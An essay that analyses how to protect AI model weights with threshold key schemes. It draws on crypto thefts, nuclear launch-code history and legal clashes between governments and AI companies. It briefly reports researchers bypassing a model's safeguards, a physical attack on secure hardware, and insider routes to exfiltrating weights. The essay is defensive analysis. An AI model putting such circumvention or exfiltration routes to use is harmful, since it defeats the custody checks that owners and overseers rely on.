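In April 2026 thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform (Fortune, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million*, 2026). Two signatures from Drift's five-member security council were enough to change who controlled the platform. The security company BlockSec found that the attacker had misled two members into signing transactions in advance, kept these until everything else was ready, and then used them in quick succession. The attacker relied on a feature that stops signed transactions from expiring.

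Having keyholders sign 13 weekly renewals at one quarterly meeting is risky because the unused approvals would be worth stealing. Each renewal should therefore name one week, one machine and one set of weights, and the hardware should reject it at any other time or place.

The largest theft so far didn't depend on fooling human signers. On 29 October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. Binance's *Security Incident Update* said the next day that the company had found no evidence of a leaked private key. Binance first said that someone had used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach a system that could submit withdrawals. It later found other points of breach but had not described them when The Straits Times published *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026). Joshua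 Chu, a lawyer quoted in that article, suggested that the attackers had "hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money".

A cryptocurrency exchange pays customers around the clock, so it keeps some wallets that sign without a human. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains how the attackers took over the largest of these. They needed the wallet to sign an instruction giving them control, and the instruction had to include the number of the wallet's next transaction. That number kept changing because the wallet was constantly paying out. So they had the wallet sign fifty copies with consecutive numbers, which a human signer would probably have questioned. The network accepted one copy and ignored the other 49, and the attackers gained control of more than $2.5 billion.

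A key broker, the service that releases a model's data key to an approved machine, is also an automatic system. Storing the key in an HSM doesn't help if an attacker can send commands to the HSM. A company could let the broker automatically renew permission for machines that keyholders have already approved, and require human approval for everything else. An attacker who hijacked the broker could then keep an approved machine running for longer, but couldn't send the weights somewhere new.

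These cases show how shared approval fails but can't show how often, because wallets that are never robbed rarely make the news. They do give a good idea of the attackers. TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, was highly confident that the group behind the Bybit theft also robbed Binance. Fortune cites an estimate that North Korea stole $2 billion of cryptocurrency in 2025, around 60 percent of the total stolen that year. People who hold shares of a frontier model's key should expect attackers about as capable as these.

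### The cryptographers who lost a key

The opposite failure happened in November 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of professional cryptographers. The IACR used an online voting system that encrypts ballots and divides the decryption key among three trustees. All three had to help decrypt the result, so that no two could collude to change the outcome or read individual votes.

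After voting closed in an IACR election, nobody could recover the result because one trustee had permanently lost their key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement quoted in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025). It reran the election from 21 November to 20 December, this time letting any two of the three trustees decrypt the result (IACR, 2025). The technology news site DIGIT reported that the association also promised written procedures for trustees and replaced the one who had lost the key.

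One of Schneier's readers pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Another suggested giving shares to five trustees and requiring three. That would again protect against two dishonest trustees and still allow for two lost shares.

The loss delayed the association by only about a month because its members could vote again. A company transferring weights can also start again while it still has the original. Once it has deleted the original, losing too many shares could make the model unrecoverable. If a running model needs regular permission from the keyholders, losing too many shares would stop it even if the weights were intact.

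### The eight zeros

People who worry about being locked out tend to make the key easy to get. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that before 1977 US Air Force crews unlocked their missiles with a code that everyone knew, 00000000. He said this was because Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, feared delaying an authorised launch more than it feared an unauthorised one.

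When members of Congress asked about the claim, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the air force's own documents. A manual in force in 1973 showed a panel with eight code switches, to be set to 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist had a step for turning a switch beside the code switches but none for entering a code. A checklist from 1978 included one. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which described a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it to crews with the launch order.

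Both sides may be partly right. The 1973 manual also said that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. The zeros could have been a resting position, with the real code stored inside the equipment, in which case the air force's denial would be literally true. But Blair's more important point would still hold. A secret code would not have restrained the crews if turning a switch supplied it, and the official history indicates that before 1977 they had everything in the room that they needed to unlock the missiles.

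The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty. This weakened the two-person rule, so it needed a lock that the officer who was awake couldn't open. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* describes crews travelling to the launch sites, opening them up and working for as long as 20 hours to update the codes.

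A laboratory running a model would be similarly tempted to keep a copy of the data key on site, because that is the simplest fix if the machine restarts while the keyholders are asleep. To find out whether the keyholders are really needed, an inspector should ask what the night shift can do without calling anyone.

### How many keyholders?

A threshold has to guard against both theft and loss, and changing the number of keyholders can make one less likely but the other more likely. Suppose each keyholder has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted over a year and, separately, a 5 percent chance of losing their share. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good data on either risk.

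When two keyholders are both needed, a theft requires both to be corrupt, but losing either share locks everyone out. If each keyholder independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt and a 5 percent chance of losing their share, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, and the chance of a lockout is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

If any two of three keyholders can reconstruct the key, three different pairs could steal it. The chance that exactly two keyholders are corrupt is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three are is 0.01³, for a total of about 0.03 percent. A lock-out now takes two lost shares, so the same calculation with a 5 percent chance of losing each share gives 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent.

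| Rule | Chance of theft | Chance of lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 at each of two institutions | 0.000009% | 1.4% |

The IACR switched from the arrangement in the third row to the one in the fourth. On these figures, the switch made a lock-out about 20 times less likely and a conspiracy about 300 times more likely. That was probably a sensible trade for a society electing its treasurer.

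A 2 of 2 scheme is better than 2 of 3 if a theft would be more than about 450 times as bad as a lock-out. That may well be the case, despite the very poor reliability of 2 of 2, if a lock-out means sending a courier again and a theft means losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A 3 of 5 scheme makes both theft and lock-out less likely than either of the others does, but it requires finding five suitable people.

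The last row shows the rule proposed earlier for a transfer between a company and a laboratory. The chance of theft is about 1 in 11 million, which is implausibly low.

### When keyholders fail together

All these figures are valid only if the keyholders fail independently. In 1855 all three safes on the train had the same pair of locks, so two copied keys would have opened every one. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common cause. At Bybit the common cause was a website that the keyholders shared.

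Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance in a year that some common cause, such as a flaw in shared software or an order from a shared boss, exposes every share at once. The chance of theft becomes 0.5 percent plus 99.5 percent of the figure in the table:

- 2 of 2: 0.51 percent;
- 2 of 3: 0.53 percent;
- 3 of 5: 0.50 percent;
- 2 of 3 at each of two institutions: 0.50 percent.

The common cause now accounts for at least 94 percent of the risk in every case. Going from 2 of 3 to 3 of 5 keyholders used to cut the risk of theft by a factor of 30, but now makes almost no difference. Cutting the common cause from 0.5 to 0.1 percent would lower the total for 2 of 3 to 0.13 percent, a level that adding any number of keyholders could not reach.

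Chainflip, a service for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, divides its signing key among 150 computers run by participants in its network. At least 100 of them must take part in signing a transaction, and the network replaces the key every three days. But in 2026 an attacker took $12 million with a transaction validly signed by that key, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. If each computer had an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least 100 being compromised at once would be about 1 in 10^160. The attacker almost certainly found a weakness that all the computers shared, or a place where the whole key could be read. Chainflip said it had identified and fixed the cause but did not publish what it was.

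Keyholders who buy the same equipment can also share a weakness. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that owners of more than 300 Ledger wallets, small devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, lost at least $86 million. Ledger traced the affected devices to a single reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and antenna that captured the owner's secret and sent it to the thieves over the mobile network. A company that bought six of these devices for its keyholders in one order could have lost all six shares to the thieves before the transfer began.

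### Making keyholders more independent

The most valuable step is to separate the two institutions' systems. In the example above, one common cause exposed all six shares. If each institution instead uses its own software, devices and administrators, so that a common cause at one doesn't affect the other, each has about a 0.53 percent chance of losing control of its half of the key. A thief needs both halves, and the chance of getting them is 0.0053², or roughly 1 in 36,000, compared with 1 in 200 when the institutions used the same systems.

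Choosing keyholders from different employers does much to keep them independent, partly because no single manager can pressure or dismiss them all. An order from a superior or a court needs to be addressed separately. A third institution, such as an auditor or a university, could also hold key shares if the two principals wanted a neutral party whose approval was always necessary.

Devices should differ within each institution too. A workable rule is that no single product or supplier should account for enough shares to meet the threshold. A 2-of-3 scheme then needs three different devices, each from a different supplier, while in a 3-of-5 scheme two people can use the same type. The drawbacks are that somebody has to maintain several products, and that with more types, at least one is more likely to have a flaw. But a flaw in one type would expose too few shares to rebuild the key.

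The Bybit theft began on a software developer's computer, and Binance at first traced its loss to an engineer's laptop. A keyholder should therefore treat any networked office computer as already compromised and keep the key share on a separate, single-purpose device with its own screen.

Separate verification is harder to arrange than separate hardware because keyholders tend to get their information from the same source. If all four rely on the same email, their approvals amount to only one check. At least one keyholder on each side should therefore get the machine's measurement directly from the people who inspected it, and should phone the other side on a number exchanged in person before the transfer.

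### Replacing a share and getting back in

A keyholder who has lost a share can't know whether somebody else has found it, so the others should treat it as stolen. They can use Shamir's method to replace every share without changing the key, which makes the missing share useless. They should do this quickly, because a 2 of 3 scheme that has lost one share needs both of the remaining ones, and the chance of a lock-out in the following year is 9.75 percent.

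The IACR evidently learned of its loss only when it needed the key. A quarterly test would find most losses earlier. In each test, the keyholder's device decrypts a short random message, which proves that the share still works, without revealing the share. If the keyholders replace any missing share after each test, a lock-out happens only when two of the three lose theirs within the same quarter. Using the earlier figures, this reduces the yearly risk of a lock-out with a 2-of-3 scheme from about 0.7 to 0.2 percent.

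Emergency access is more dangerous. Suppose a 3 of 5 scheme lets any two keyholders release the key if the others can't be reached. The chance that at least two of the five are corrupt is about 0.1 percent, a hundred times the chance for three. A thief would choose the emergency route, so the scheme is only as secure as its emergency threshold. A delay would reduce some of this risk. When two keyholders asked for emergency release, the system would notify all five through several channels and wait a week for any of them to object. A corrupt pair would then have to keep the other three from objecting for a week. But the delay would also make the procedure useless in a crisis that lasts a day.

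The transfer itself should probably have no emergency procedure. As long as the company keeps the original, a lock-out means only a few days' delay and another courier, which is better than creating a second way to access the weights. The company should delete its copy only after the recipient has loaded the model and shown that its own keyholders can restore it from the encrypted file.

A model in daily use needs more, such as a rehearsal with the harmless stand-in model suggested earlier. The organiser could tell one keyholder at each institution, without warning the others, to stay away and not answer the phone. The institutions would then learn, before a real absence, whether the remaining keyholders can restore the model that day and whether anyone on the night shift gets around the absence by using a spare copy of the key.

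## Can custody rules stop a government or a company's own leaders?

A chief executive who employs the keyholders, or an official who commands the guards, can often change custody rules that a thief would have to break. A surprise rehearsal can reveal that the night shift has a spare key, but not what the keyholders would do if a chief executive or a minister ordered them to hand over their shares of the key.

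### The person the two-person rule leaves out

Nuclear custody does very little to restrain the person at the top. A Minuteman launch takes four officers, but only the American president can order it, and the order needs no one else's agreement. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a history of launch authority published by the Federation of American Scientists, traces this "sole authority" to a National Security Council paper of 1948. The authority rests mostly on policy tradition, backed by the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, but that "history had given him this power."

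The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. Generals had planned the first atomic bombings largely without Truman, and Knight-Boyle thinks this was probably a major reason he took control of the decision in August 1945. Coded locks on the weapons also restrain the armed forces, but they don't protect against a reckless order from the president.

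The remaining check is that someone down the chain of command might refuse. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for Minuteman duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. In the summer of 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House, although he had no clear legal authority to do so.

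A two-person rule for weights has the same limit. It restrains engineers, couriers and administrators, but not a person who can lawfully instruct both members of the pair.

### Ukraine's inherited missiles

Ukraine is the closest nuclear precedent for a host holding someone else's locked asset. The Soviet Union had some 29,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up in 1991, according to Budjeryn (2022). The arsenal left in Ukraine, which *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn) calls the world's third largest, included 176 long-range missiles, but Moscow kept the launch codes.

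*An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995) records that Soviet forces began withdrawing the smaller battlefield weapons to Russia before the collapse. The last ones left Ukraine by May 1992. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who led Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, told RFE/RL that many people objected informally. But parts of the military, including the weapons' guards, still answered to Moscow, so officers who were ordered to send the weapons away obeyed.

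The long-range missiles took longer. On 30 December 1991 the new states agreed in Minsk that the Russian president would decide on any nuclear use "by agreement with" the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to the text quoted in Russia in Global Affairs. This resembled a dual key on paper, but Ukraine had no device that could block a launch from Moscow. It did have the territory, the bases and, increasingly, the loyalty of the troops, so Russia could not simply collect the missiles.

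Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the codes and gained full operational control within 12 to 18 months. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise judges that Ukraine lacked key parts of a weapons programme but could have developed them relatively quickly. Nobody tested these estimates, but they are plausible for a country whose factories had built some of the missiles.

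Ukraine's decision to give up the warheads was political. It agreed to do so in January 1994, about 25 months after independence. By the analysts' estimate, that was enough time to defeat the locks, but Ukraine chose not to. The United States threatened to isolate it, Russia threatened to cut off its oil and gas, and it received security assurances and compensation. Budjeryn adds that international rules on who may legitimately possess nuclear weapons contributed more than most accounts suggest. The locks still mattered, because Ukraine would have negotiated from a very different position if it had been able to launch the weapons on its first day of independence.

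If a state inherited model weights in the same situation, its access would depend on whether the model was running. It could work on an encrypted file for 18 months without the key and get nothing, but if it inherited a data centre with the model loaded, it might need only the 15-minute physical attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025. However, a delay of 12 to 18 months would matter more for weights than it did for warheads, since open models now take three to seven months to catch up.

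### Cyprus, Incirlik and the Sahara

In July 1974 the military government of Greece backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Both countries had American nuclear bombs on alert aircraft, and many tactical weapons still had no permissive action link (PAL). The United States took the bombs off the aircraft and moved warheads from Greek air defence units into storage. Neither government is known to have resisted. American custodians therefore secured the weapons with the consent of both governments, which were close to war with each other but not with the United States. Greece left NATO's military command that August, but American bombs stayed in the country until 2001.

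The danger at Incirlik air base in July 2016 came from a split within Turkey's armed forces. Tanker aircraft from the base had refuelled jets flown by the coup's supporters, and the base's Turkish commander reportedly asked the Americans for asylum before his arrest, but they refused. The plotters needed aircraft and the government needed to retake the base, so the American hydrogen bombs stored there were not much use to either side, and the guards and locks protecting them did not have to stop anyone.

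In April 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence. A nuclear device with no code lock was awaiting a test at Reggane in the Sahara. Maurice Challe, one of the four, reportedly asked the general in charge of the test not to detonate the device and to keep it for the plotters. De Gaulle's government ordered the test to go ahead, and the device exploded on 25 April with a yield of less than a kiloton, well below what its designers had planned. The coup collapsed within a day. Historians disagree about whether fear of capture hurried the test, and it isn't clear that the plotters could have done much with an experimental device. If the fear was real, the outcome depended on the loyalty of the officers at the site, and the government could secure the device only by destroying it.

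A company's custodians could do the same by wiping the host's machines, provided the host had no other copy. The company would lose less than France did, since it would normally still have the original.

None of these cases shows that a lock can stop anyone, because nobody is known to have attacked one, though locks may have discouraged some attempts. In each case the owner also depended on people at the site who still obeyed it, or on a host that had reasons to avoid a conflict with it. An AI company has no army and little diplomatic influence, so it would depend more on the lock than any nuclear power has.

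### What a government can compel

A government that wants weights stored on its own territory can usually seek a court order before it sends soldiers. It might ask for a key, the machines, a signature on altered software, or the company's labour.

Courts have ordered people to hand over keys. In 2013 the FBI wanted the encryption keys of Lavabit, a small email service that Edward Snowden had used. Its owner, Ladar Levison, supplied them as a printout in type almost too small to read. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He did so after two days, then closed the service. In Britain, refusing a lawful demand for a key can mean up to two years in prison, or five in national security cases.

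Splitting the key complicates such an order but does not defeat it. Under the rule proposed earlier, two of three keyholders at the company and two of three at the laboratory must take part. If the government owns the laboratory, it already employs the keyholders there, so only the company's half of the key restrains it, but a judge can order all three company keyholders to comply on the same day.

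A government could bypass the keys by getting a search warrant for the company's data centre, where the servers hold readable weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would make the weights harder to extract, but the government would control the building and could take as much time as it wanted.

The FBI's dispute with Apple in 2015 and 2016 is the best guide to whether a government can compel a company to sign software. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that would help it unlock iPhones, which would run only software that Apple had signed. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that a magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because it sought authority that Congress had chosen not to give. The equivalent for weights would be an order to sign a version of the software that copies the model out, which every machine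 would accept as genuine.

Rozenshtein mainly discusses a stronger law, the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and, when he wrote in February 2026, was due to expire that September. It lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue, a power the government uses routinely. The president can also require a company to accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government has barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, except for medical supplies during the pandemic.

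On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the law against Anthropic to remove contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Rozenshtein thought the result would depend on whether the government was demanding an existing product or a new one. The same model on different terms looks like an existing product, so the breadth of the law arguably favours the government. A model retrained to remove its safeguards looks like a new product, and by default companies may reject orders for things they don't supply.

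On that reasoning, most AI companies could argue that they sell answers and have never supplied the weights. OpenAI would find this harder to argue because it has already delivered a set of weights to Los Alamos. Agreeing to one transfer with safeguards may therefore make it easier for a government to demand another without them.

Rozenshtein also points out that the government doesn't need to win in court if the threat is credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Refusing an order under the act is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to intervene. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat against Anthropic by the end of the week and chosen to blacklist the company instead.

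### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government may want a model switched off, which can be easier than taking it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order under American export control law covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as barring access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

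Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which says the original letter did not explain the government's concern.

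The government did this by sending the company a letter, without needing a key or touching a machine. The letter worked because the company could switch the models off and had a legal duty to obey. A split key would have made no difference, since keyholders can refuse to unlock a model but can't keep it running against the company's wishes.

Such an order would let the supplier's government use the supplier's lock to control a model transferred abroad. Suppose an allied laboratory had been running Fable 5 on permissions that expired weekly, and the order had covered it. Any 18-day period includes at least two renewal dates, so the laboratory's copy would have stopped working, though a copy without a lock would not have. Pakistan's worry about hidden switches in American PALs therefore looks reasonable, even if the Americans who offered the locks were sincere.

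The ban on foreign employees could also disable a key scheme by accident. If two of a company's three keyholders were foreign nationals, and a court decided that using a key share counts as access to the model, the company could not assemble its half of the key until it replaced them, which might itself require their shares.

### When the chief executive gives the order

A company's chief executive is probably the person best placed to take its weights. Habryka's scenario, in which a senior executive orders a team to extract a model, applies within the company that made the model, where nobody would have to break into the hardware. The executive can tell one engineer to request access and another to approve it, and give both a plausible reason. If a keyholder refuses, the executive can appoint someone more willing to comply.

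Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public safety policy, defines which insiders the company promises to stop. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the security standard of the time originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that promise. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, which would presumably include a chief executive.

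The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the changes since then focus more on oversight of its leaders. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects members of Anthropic's board, can request external review of the company's risk reports. It must also approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. Employees have more ways to report breaches of the policy, with rules against retaliation. These measures make it more likely that somebody outside management would learn of an improper export. But they don't give the trust a decryption key, so it could not block an export by withholding one.

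Giving such a body a required share of the key would be a fairly small technical change. The rule would also have to cover the ways round it:

- The chief executive must not be able to dismiss the outside keyholders or set their pay.
- Replacing a keyholder should take the same approvals as releasing the key.
- Changing the software that enforces the rule should take them too.

Even then, the outside share would protect only encrypted copies. The company's servers run the model all day, and its leaders control the people who maintain those servers.

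Formal authority can also give way under pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its undisputed power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A trust that refused to release a key might face the same pressure from staff, investors and a government at once, but its refusal would at least keep the file closed while they argued.

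### Shares held abroad or by other branches

Moving a share out of the country helps only if the company loses control of it. American courts can order a company to produce things it controls overseas, so a share in a foreign subsidiary's safe is not much harder to reach than one at head office. An independent foundation in Switzerland, with keyholders the company can neither instruct nor replace, would be out of the courts' direct reach, and a judge could not sensibly fine the company for failing to hand over a share it has no power to obtain.

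But the foundation's own government could then compel it, which would give a foreign state a veto over an American model. That may be the intention for a shared model, but a weapons laboratory would be right to reject it.

A constitutional version of the same idea would keep the shares in the country but outside the executive. Reformers have proposed similar checks on nuclear weapons. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2018 that the defense secretary should certify that a first-use order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal. Critics mostly worry about time, since a president warned of incoming missiles might have ten minutes to decide. That objection is weak for a transfer of weights, which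 takes days anyway.

A legislature can hold a share that no single party controls. In the United States, eight members of Congress, always four from each party, already receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings. They are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. If any five could approve a transfer, every approval would need at least one vote from each party. The four minority members could also block every transfer by voting together, and in a polarised Congress they might do so for reasons unrelated to the model.

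A court could hold a share and release it when the government showed legal grounds, much as judges already approve search warrants. Judges with permanent appointments are harder to dismiss than employees, but they tend to defer to the executive on military questions. In an early order in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during an armed conflict. A judge who held a share might well release it in the very cases where the system's designers hoped for a refusal.

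Requiring more institutions also makes a lock-out more likely. If each institution has three keyholders and needs two of them, going from two institutions to three raises the yearly chance of a lock-out from 1.4 to about 2.2 percent, using the earlier illustrative figures. These percentages include only lost shares, and an institution deliberately refusing to cooperate is probably the greater risk.

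### Whose veto?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became an argument about whether a private company should have any say in how a military uses AI. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". During the litigation, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

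The company had no such technical control. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the military has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask. The limits on use were purely contractual. An internal Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might try to disable or alter the model during operations, but the government later backed away from the claim that the company had access to the deployed model. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

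A month later, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel blacklisting under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

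This case matters for any proposal to put a dual key on a government's copy of a model. The Pentagon blacklisted a supplier partly because it feared the supplier could switch the model off, which the supplier could not do. A permission that expires every week would create that power.

The democratic case against a company veto is strong. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can check it between elections. The keyholders at an AI company are unelected, and they might block a lawful operation because they misunderstand it, dislike the party in office or fear for their share price. Anthropic accepted in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It objected to supplying its own product for two uses, and it offered to help the department move to another vendor.

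One reason for a veto is that officials sometimes act outside the law, and elected leaders have carried out some coups. Hering's question and Schlesinger's instruction mattered because a president needs other people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that capable AI could remove this check by doing work that now requires many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If they are right, a few people who can withhold the model might replace, as a check, the thousands who could once have refused to work.

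A keyholder can't reliably tell a usurper from a lawful government that is doing something unpopular. In the Algiers putsch, officers at a remote base had to work out which generals to obey, and a foundation or a company lawyer would have less information than they did. Each side in a disputed election would call the other the usurper. Keyholders would need less judgment if their veto were tied to a published law, such as a rule that they must refuse any transfer a named court has forbidden, but this doesn't help if the usurper controls the court. Anthropic took a similar position on government checks on companies in June, when it said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and clear. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI.

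Some vetoes are easier to defend because the government agreed to them. The NATO countries that host American nuclear bombs accepted American control of the codes in advance and can send the bombs back. Similarly, a government that signs a transfer agreement with a dual key accepts the other keyholder's veto, and a later government can end the arrangement by giving up the model. But replacing a model takes time. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to replace Claude, so a military that depended on a model would reasonably want about that much notice before a supplier could withdraw. The Algiers putsch was over in less than a week, so a veto that required six months' notice would be useless against a coup. A veto fast enough to stop a coup could also stop an army in the middle of a war.

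Limiting the veto to certain actions would avoid part of this conflict. The host could run the model on the agreed machines indefinitely, but would need the other keyholders' consent to copy the weights, move them to a new site or retrain them. The other keyholders therefore could not switch off an elected government's model during an operation. A usurper who took over the ministry could keep using the model for whatever it was already doing there, but could not lawfully send a copy to a loyal army unit or retrain the model to follow orders it had refused. The usurper would have to open the servers to do either unlawfully, and would have physical access to them by controlling the building.
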